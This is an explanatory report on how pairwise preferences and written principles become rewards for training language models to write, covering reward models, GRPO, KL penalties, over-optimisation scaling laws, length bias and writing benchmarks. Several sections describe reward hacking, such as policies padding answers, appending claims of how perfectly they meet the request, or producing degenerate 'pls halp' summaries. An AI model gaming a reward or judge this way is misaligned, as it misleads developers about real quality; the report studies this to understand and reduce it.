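# Pairwise preferences and written principles as rewards for training language models to write well

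## How a comparison or a principle becomes a reward

A large language model first learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Developers then train it further to produce the answers people want. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model writes a text, a program or another model gives it a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring texts more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy and each text it produces for a prompt a rollout.

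Nobody knows how to compute the reward for creative writing directly, so developers use a proxy reward, a measured score that stands in for the quality they want. They usually build it from people's choices between two texts or from a written statement of what good writing is.

### What a program can check

Mathematics and code need no such proxy. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), the model had to put its answer to a maths problem in a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines the whole reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and −1 if it is not. A version of R1 that DeepSeek trained only on rewards of this sort, plus one for correct formatting, went from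 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. Test cases can have gaps, but however much the policy changes, it cannot make a wrong integer correct by wording the answer differently.

Two excellent short stories for the same prompt may not share a sentence, so a story can't be graded by checking whether it matches a reference answer. A program can check that a story runs to 300 words or mentions a van, but a bad story can pass both tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives creative writing as its example of a question without a definitive right answer, for which a trained model supplies the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that dependable reward models are "difficult to construct for certain tasks, such as writing".

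### From one reader's choice to a score

Suppose the policy writes two drafts for the prompt "Write a 300-word story about a woman selling her late brother's van". Draft A opens with the buyer turning the key and the radio coming on at full volume. Draft B opens with the thought that letting go is never easy. A reader picks A. The two drafts and the reader's choice make up a preference pair.

Asking for a choice looks wasteful when the reader could have given each draft a mark out of ten. But people are bad at marks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that their labellers could not give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful. Their team at OpenAI had a small language model continue excerpts from books, and paid labellers picked the best of four continuations. One of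 the goals was vivid physical description. After 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the untrained model's 86% of the time. (Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so this was a test of phrases more than of stories.)

A reader's choice between two drafts ranks only those two. To get a reward for drafts that no reader has seen, developers train a scalar reward model on thousands of pairs. They start from a language model and add a final layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a single number. One kind of reward model in *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of paired stories, works this way. It scores each story alone and is trained to score the chosen story above the rejected one.

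The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace back to the ranking of sports teams:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for drafts A and B. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the gap is 1.0 and the formula gives a 73% probability that the reader picks A. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability it assigns to the choices readers made. Our reader picked A, which the model had already assigned 73%, so the correction is small. If the reader had picked B, the correction would have been 2.7 times as strong, in the other direction.

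The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same 73%, so a story's score is meaningful only relative to another story's.

As Sun and colleagues spell out, the formula also assumes that every text has one fixed quality for its prompt, that each reader perceives that quality with some personal error, and that the difference between a reader's errors on two texts follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, when two readers disagree about a story, at least one of them has misperceived it.

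Readers of fiction often disagree because their tastes differ. Suppose 60% of readers consistently prefer spare prose and 40% consistently prefer ornate prose. The formula fits their choices with a gap of 0.41 in favour of the spare draft. It would fit the same gap if every reader wavered and chose the spare draft 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the hidden groups, and that researchers would need rankings of three or more texts. Preferences can also form a cycle. Readers might prefer A to B for its plot, B to C for its sentences and C to A for its jokes, and no three scores can reproduce that.

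The data are also sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard that compared 130 models in 1.7 million pairings, an average of more than 26,000 per model. A story typically appears in only one pair, so a reward model has to guess the story's quality from features that the story shares with others.

### Training the policy on the score

Once the reward model can score any draft, developers can train the policy against it. A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). With invented scores, one round goes like this:

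1. The policy writes several rollouts for the same prompt, say four stories about the van.
2. The reward model scores them: 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4.
3. A program subtracts the group's average (0.4) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (0.58). The results, called advantages, are 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37.
4. The algorithm makes the tokens of the first two stories more probable and the tokens of the last two less probable, in proportion to the advantages. A clipping rule discourages large jumps in a single update.

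An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1.

Standard GRPO applies one advantage to the entire rollout, so if the best story has a dull third paragraph, training reinforces that paragraph along with the good opening. Because of the division in step 3, the advantages would be the same if the four scores were a hundred times closer together. When the drafts are nearly equal in quality, a tiny quirk in the reward model's scoring therefore counts as much as a large difference in scores would. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put texts in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several finished drafts, but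 GRPO also uses the relative spacing between the scores.

Nothing in the four steps keeps the policy writing English. The reward model learned from ordinary drafts, and it may give high scores to strange ones. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent continuations if they optimised a score for positive sentiment without any constraint. So they added a KL penalty, a charge on the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The full objective is

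$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the text, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\rho$ the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For a single text the charge is $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\rho(y|x))$. If the policy has become 100 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain story, the logarithm is 4.6, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 takes 0.46 off that story's score.

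Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model. The penalty preserves some randomness in what the policy writes. It also keeps the policy writing the kinds of text on which the reward model is valid. And since their labellers judged only style, they relied on the starting model to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

The weight β on the penalty for moving away from the starting model strongly affects whose taste the trained model follows. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example of a divided readership, 60% of readers prefer the spare draft and 40% prefer the ornate one. If these are the only possible texts and the starting model writes each half the time, then with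 $\beta$ at 1 the best policy writes the spare draft 60% of the time, which matches the readers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it writes the spare draft about 58 times for every ornate one, so the 40% who prefer ornate prose almost never get it.

The strength of the KL penalty varies a lot between recipes. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1, where it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The maths recipe in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty. That seems reasonable for maths, since a check against the known answer stays correct however much the policy changes.

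The score from a learned reward model is only a proxy for quality, and a policy can raise it through features that do not make the text better. This is called reward hacking. DeepSeek found that longer training on preference-based rewards could lead to it, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Jia and colleagues describe a form specific to writing, in which the model appends a long explanation of how perfectly its text meets the request. Continuing to train after a rising proxy reward stops bringing better text is called over-optimisation.

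### Principles that decide comparisons

The standard a reward model learns from choices isn't written down. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic complained that nobody can read and summarise tens of thousands of human labels. They wanted people to be able to read the aims of training, so they wrote sixteen principles about harmlessness.

The team used the principles to compare replies. They showed a language model a conversation, two candidate replies marked (A) and (B), and one of sixteen principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The model's probabilities for A and B became the label for that pair. The team made 182,831 comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and fitted a scalar reward model to the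 mixture. Then they trained the policy on the reward model's scores. They did not use the principles to score replies directly during this training, and once the pairs were labelled, the procedure was the same as with human preferences.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm, but they were judging harmlessness and had been told to favour replies that were not evasive. When the team trained the policy for too long, it put boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of its replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

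In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether principles make a judge (any language model that compares or grades texts) more accurate on a set of difficult chat comparisons. GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to the correct choice, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker model, gained more, going from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the filtered ones. The experiment shows that well-chosen principles help a judge, but the researchers needed the correct answers, in the form of preference labels, to identify those principles.

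A written principle here is a general statement of what good writing is, such as "prefer the concrete detail to the abstract remark." A rubric is a list of separate criteria, often written for one prompt. For the van story, the criteria might be that the brother never appears directly, the buyer speaks at least once, and the price comes up. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) similarly distinguishes fixed rubrics from rubrics made for a single query. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research reports, each rubric item has a weight. A judge marks each item 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weighted marks combine into the reward.

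The argument for rubrics is that a concrete item leaves a judge less room for its own biases. This is plausible for an item such as "the buyer speaks", but much less so for "the ending feels earned", which remains a matter of taste. A story can also satisfy every item and still be dull. The field uses the terms "rubric" and "principle" loosely. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) prompts a model to generate rubrics and tag each item as either a "Hard Rule" or a "Principle", while Jia and colleagues combine general writing principles with new ones that their judge writes for each pair of texts.

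A scalar reward model takes in a text and returns a number, so it has no obvious place for a principle. A generative reward model can take a principle or rubric as input along with the text, and it writes an assessment before giving its scores or choice. Liu and colleagues point out that this assessment also varies from run to run, so developers can sample many assessments and add up the scores, whereas a scalar model always gives the same text the same number. Some generative models score texts individually, and others only compare them.

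Developers often chain the two kinds. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 judge each pair of answers four times, shuffling which answer came first. DeepSeek then kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner and trained a scalar reward model on them. V3 made the choices in those pairs, although DeepSeek describes its reward models as a way to capture human preferences.

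### Agreement before and after training

Before a policy is trained on any such signal, the first question is how often the signal agrees with readers. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which a judge or reward model picks the text that people picked. Chance is 50%, and the realistic ceiling is well below 100% because people often disagree with one another. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the most positive of four continuations, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They agreed only 38% of the time with their hired labellers, whose choices were used to train the reward model.

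A reward model that matches readers' judgments before training may stop matching them afterwards, because training changes the texts. It steers the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including texts it scores highly by mistake. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect on medical questions. Before training, a weaker judge agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of rubric items. Of the items that the weaker judge newly credited during training, all three stronger models rejected 39% early on and 65% by the end.

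That panel consisted of language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues avoid calling it ground truth. Other checks are more circular. DeepSeek used the prompt format of ArenaHard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, when it had V3 label the training pairs. R1's ArenaHard score then rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the stage that introduced the preference reward. Human evaluation can be circular too. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers who had trained it, since a good result shows only that the model has learned to please those labellers.

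## Summaries trained on human comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning to train language models to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens. They followed the method of Ziegler and colleagues, but used bigger models and supervised the labellers much more closely. Readers preferred the model's summaries to the ones people had written. The team also deliberately over-trained some policies to find out how far they could optimise against the reward model before the summaries got worse.

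### Whose judgment went into the labels

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. The researchers trained models to imitate the users' summaries, then showed labellers a post with two summaries and asked which was better. Some pairs included the user's own summary, and in others both summaries came from various versions of the model. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

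These choices were based on the researchers' own standard. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and hired labellers because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. New labellers practised on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Its instructions put faithfulness to the essence of the post first among six criteria and style last, where style meant matching that of the original post.

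The extra supervision fixed a problem in the work of Ziegler and colleagues, where labellers liked summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. On a sample of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Across the training data, two labellers agreed on 72% of pairs. A majority vote of three labellers matched the researchers more often than a single labeller did (77% against 72%), but the team usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

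People still disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs, even with two-line texts, a written standard and trained labellers. Stiennon and colleagues considered a good summary fairly easy to define, but they warned that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard for tasks where people disagree about what is good.

### How often readers preferred the result

The team trained scalar reward models on the comparisons and used them to train policies with PPO and a KL penalty. Labellers then chose between each policy's summary and the one the Reddit user had written. They preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate users' summaries, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, it was about 70%.

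Part of this was due to length. The trained policies wrote close to the 48-token limit, and a longer summary can include more of the post. To control for length, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted labellers' choices from which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero, which corresponds to equal lengths, reduced the larger policy's 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over an imitation-only model of the same size.

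On news articles, by contrast, controlling for length improved the model's results. The larger policy, with no further training, wrote news summaries averaging 175 characters, against 314 for the reference summaries, and labellers rated its summaries a little lower (5.25 against 5.54 out of 7). After controlling for length, its summaries scored higher than the references, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of the work.

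The same hired and trained labellers provided both the training labels and these verdicts, which Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous. The researchers reduced the danger by judging some of the evaluation pairs themselves. They agreed with the labellers 73% of the time, as often as the labellers agreed with one another.

### Training past the peak

To test over-optimisation, the team trained a range of policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the users had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation, labellers preferred them much less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

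The paper prints samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two finished policies. One user had written that the fridge broke a month ago, the landlord hadn't repaired it, and all he wanted was a cold beer. The over-optimised summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends "please pls halp". The summaries of a post about taking up gymnastics and one about a roommate's rent follow nearly the same pattern, in which somebody acts stubbornly, this is "negatively effecting" something, and the writer begs for help. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

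Another test in the paper suggests where the begging came from. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original above the altered version only 34% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the larger model. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where a faithful summary often ends with a request for advice. A small reward model could easily learn to reward the request itself, and "pls halp" looks like the result of a policy exploiting this. This is an inference, since the over-optimised policy was trained against an earlier reward model.

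The reward model agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time when both summaries in a pair came from the larger imitation-only model, but 62.3% of the time when both came from the finished policy. This drop is weaker evidence of over-optimisation than it seems, because the labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%. Both rates probably fell because the finished policy's summaries were harder to tell apart.

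### A formula for over-optimisation

Drawing the full curve takes far more judgments than anyone wants to pay people for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It had itself learned from human choices between answers to everyday instructions. The experiment went as follows:

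1. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model scored both. The higher-scoring answer always counted as the preferred one.
2. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these artificial preference pairs. They served as the proxies.
3. The researchers optimised a policy against one proxy at a time.
4. The gold model scored the resulting answers. Because the policy never trained on the gold score, that score could stand for what people really wanted.

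They optimised with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any training. For both, they measured how far the output had moved from the starting model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4.

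Two formulas fitted the gold score $R$, with the starting model's score set to zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The number $a$ governs the early improvement and $b$ governs how fast it erodes. Both depend on the method and on the proxy.

Under best-of-n with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the gold score is 0.9 at $d = 1$. It peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$, drops to 1.6 at $d = 8$, and returns to zero at $d = 10$, where the answers are no better than the starting model's. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who sees only the proxy can't tell that the gold score has peaked.

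These numbers were chosen for convenience. No one will reach $d = 5$ by best-of-n, since it would take about 200 billion drafts per prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 drafts, a $d$ of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula from runs of at most 1,000 drafts, so the larger run tested its predictions, and the formula held.

Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. On the same scale, the finished Reddit summarisers were about 4 from their starting models, and the policy that produced the fridge summary was at about 16. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the reinforcement-learning formula peaks at a $d$ of 4.5 and returns to zero at 12.2. Whatever the coefficients, it returns to zero at 2.7 times the $d$ of its peak, compared with twice for best-of-n.

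For the gold score to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about texts unlike those it learned from. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were just the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, more optimisation would always raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score. If the noise varied as much as the gold score, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score.

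Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave higher gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. At any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the KL penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

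### What a simulated reader leaves out

The gold model ranks a given pair the same way every time, so the experiment doesn't include disagreement between readers. The gold score can't measure whether a policy has improved for one group of readers at the expense of another.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out errors in the labels themselves. Their curves measure the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but people's labels can also differ from what people want, for instance when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to be good. They add that their setup might not transfer to real readers because reward models resemble one another. If the proxy and the gold model both score a certain flourish too highly, the gold score rises as the policy learns to use it, and this counts as an improvement even though a reader would see a tic. The gold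 model also learned from ordinary answers, so its scores for very strange ones are extrapolations too.

Newer experiments also use a simulated reader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law also accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, under both best-of-n and another way of shifting the policy towards high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's choices as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, which is the shape of the best-of-n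 formula. The exact form is therefore less certain than the general rise and fall, which also appeared in the 2020 test with human labellers. Coefficients fitted to chat answers cannot be used to locate the peak for short stories.

### Length, the first shortcut

Gao and colleagues use length as an example of systematic error. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. They had seen this happen in other experiments at OpenAI. The Reddit reward models already favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it longer, the larger reward model scored the new version higher 89% of the time, about as often as human judges chose it. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model scored the new version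 higher 66% of the time (62.6% in the paper's main text), while human judges chose it 76% of the time.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of preference training came from length alone. They trained policies on three datasets of answers and conversations, grouped the outputs by length into bands 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain that remained within a band could not be due to length. They also ran PPO without a reward model, rewarding answers only for how close they came to a target length set above the starting model's average.

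| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins against starting model, learned reward | Wins against starting model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human labellers | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Forum upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Model prompted to write better and worse replies | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

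A reward based only on token count did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. Twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models judged the wins. Those models may themselves favour length, and people did not confirm either gain. But the annotators were not simply picking the longer text. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the length-trained policy won 56% with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers with description instead. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

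The labellers preferred longer answers only slightly. On WebGPT, a rule that always picks the longer answer matches their choices 55.7% of the time. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers found that the model made low-confidence predictions on most training pairs, and that its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. It had trouble learning the subtler reasons for people's choices, so its rewards favoured length more strongly than the labellers did.

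They tried to remove the effect by balancing the training pairs so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. This worked very well on Stack, where the new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the standard policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was only 52.6% accurate, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed. None of their other remedies worked on all three datasets either.

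The bias toward length persists in recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.47 between reward and length, even for reward models trained to eliminate the bias. Generative reward models have the problem too. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports that correcting the judge for length in advance often failed once training began. The company therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever the policy started to exploit its length bias.

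Training can now raise a model's score without lengthening its answers, though. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A variant that rescales the reward by length raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. A language model judges that benchmark, so the result shows that the trained model can satisfy such a judge without padding, but not that readers would notice an improvement.

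Length is also the easiest shortcut to detect, because a program can count tokens. But in the 2024 experiments on direct preference training, correcting for length did not prevent the decline from over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) offers a reason: reward models rely on several superficial features that tend to accompany quality, and when developers penalise one, optimisation shifts to the others.

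## Two tests of whether reward models recognise better writing

To test whether a reward model recognises better writing, researchers collect pairs of texts that people have judged, try to remove easy clues such as length, and measure how often the model picks the text people preferred. Two datasets of this kind gave very different results. On *LitBench*, which a Stanford team assembled from stories on Reddit, the best scalar reward model picked the readers' favourite in 78% of pairs. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, on which four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, little better than guessing. Different people judged the texts in the two datasets, and only the Stanford team had trained its reward models on judgments of stories.

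### Upvotes from a writing forum

*LitBench* takes its stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post prompts, reply to them with stories, and upvote the stories they like. When two stories answer the same prompt, the dataset counts the one with more upvotes as better.

Raw upvotes are a noisy measure, partly because an early story has longer to collect them. The team therefore applied several filters:

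- Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens.
- The gap in upvotes had to be at least 25% of the higher count, so 14 against 10 was enough.
- The story with more upvotes had to be the later of the two, which meant it had won with less time to collect votes.
- After these steps the winner was the longer story in 65% of pairs, so the team discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

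This left 43,827 training pairs, all from before 2023, and 2,480 test pairs of later stories, which average 550 words. The filters made a difference. When the team ignored posting times, a small reward model levelled off at 65%, even with 395,000 training pairs. Without the length balancing, it levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

These labels reflect the taste of one forum's members. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke, while many losing ones felt dry. Grammatical errors and incoherence did not generally distinguish the losers. One prompt asked for a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone, pours out shampoo and washes her hair.

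The team also used a small neural network to find features that separated winning stories from losing ones. Detailed inner thoughts and witty dialogue counted in a story's favour, and long passages of world-building against it. A simple model using only such features reached 61.2%. The researchers acknowledge that upvotes also depend on social dynamics, the time of posting and the author's reputation.

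### Scores from eleven annotators

Language models wrote all the texts in WritingPreferenceBench. Two creative-writing instructors sketched tasks in 51 categories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the sketches into full prompts. One prompt is for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, and another is for a review of an outdoor jacket. Much of the dataset is not literature, since the categories also include product manuals, résumés and slogans. Twenty models each wrote five texts per prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

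Ying and colleagues hired eleven annotators through a professional service, four for English and seven for Chinese, and trained them for eight hours. The annotators scored each text from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the text was original and good enough to publish, a 2 meant it was competent but predictable, and a 1 meant it was formulaic. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and nothing else, such as a large difference in length, could explain the choice. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

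This procedure gives more control than counting upvotes, but the English labels reflect the taste of four people applying a written rubric. Another group might choose differently, since professional writers and ordinary readers often disagree about which text is better.

### What the judges scored

The table gives the range of pairwise accuracy for each kind of judge. *LitBench* calls a model generative even if it writes only the letter A or B, so results for models that write only a letter have a separate row.

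| Kind of judge | *LitBench* | WritingPreferenceBench, English | WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 78% (best) | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% |
| Generative reward models that only name a winner | 78% (best) | – | – |
| Generative reward models that reason first | 72% | 56.8–81.8% | 50.3–73.3% |
| Judges with no training for the task | 58.1–73.1% | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% |

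In *Beyond Correctness*, the six results for generative reward models average 64.6% accuracy. The 81.8% reported in the abstract is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and two related models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%.

Judges with no training for the task averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues call this, and the 52.7% for scalar models, statistically indistinguishable from chance. But some individual models were not guessing. A scalar model called RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, which random guessing would almost never produce. OpenAI's o3 scored only 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, too far below 50% to be bad luck, so something systematic led it to choose the texts that annotators had rejected. Its criteria may have differed from theirs, or the order of the two texts may have influenced its choices.

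Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 263 of these pairs in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always picked the first text would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, Kimi K2.6 55.9% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. With this few pairs, the margin of error is about six points either way. Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% but left the other two scores unchanged or slightly lower.

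The order of the texts had a large effect on some judges. When the researchers swapped the two texts in each pair, GPT-5.2 chose a different text as better on 46.0% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 62.0%. Kimi K2.6 was more consistent, changing its choice on only 10.6%, but it still agreed with the annotators little more than half the time.

*LitBench* tried six prompts for its untrained judges and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. Three of the six prompts asked the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, so some of the scores in that row may partly reflect knowledge of Reddit.

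The results table in *Beyond Correctness* also appears to contain an error, which remains in the January 2026 version. The English rows for two different scalar models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have the same average of 46.8% and the same scores in seven of the eight genres. In the eighth, the scores are 48.0% and 49.0%. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving out both rows would raise the scalar average only from 52.7% to 54.7%. The error matters more for the claim that larger reward models are no better, because Skywork-Gemma is the only large scalar model in the test. Its Chinese result, 51.2% against 52.0% for a smaller Skywork model, still supports the claim.

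### Swings between genres

Ying and colleagues emphasise that accuracy varies widely by genre, from 18.2% to 81.8% among the scalar models, and infer that the models have memorised brittle rules for particular genres. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where AceMath-7B scored lowest and Skywork-Gemma highest. Nearly every accuracy in that genre is a multiple of one eleventh, so it probably has about 11 pairs, of which AceMath-7B got two right and Skywork-Gemma nine. Someone guessing would get two or fewer of 11 right about 3% of the time, so a few such scores are to be expected with 21 models and several tiny genres.

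The results for English scripts are harder to explain by chance. The percentages imply about 23 pairs, and 13 of the 14 untrained judges scored below 50%, three of them at 17.4%. The judges mostly agreed with one another and disagreed with the annotators. This may be because the annotators' guidelines for scripts covered stage directions, sound effects and props, while the judges' prompt mentioned only creativity, style and emotional resonance. A policy trained on these judges' choices would learn to write the kind of script that the annotators marked down.

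### Errors or quality

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors and do not learn to recognise quality. They argue this because reward models score 95% on RewardBench, where many of the worse replies are unsafe, false or fail to follow instructions, but only 52.7% on a test without such faults. But the two tests differ in much more than the presence of errors. A cleaner experiment would be to add errors to some of the same stories and test the same reward models on both versions.

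Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, tested the error-spotting half of this claim. They took 550 writing prompts with five requirements each, covering content, style, format and length. DeepSeek-R1 answered each prompt five times, first with all the requirements and then with one, two, three and four removed. The researchers assumed that each removed requirement made the answer worse, and a reward model had to rank the five answers in that order. They named the benchmark W²Bench in the version they published in July 2026.

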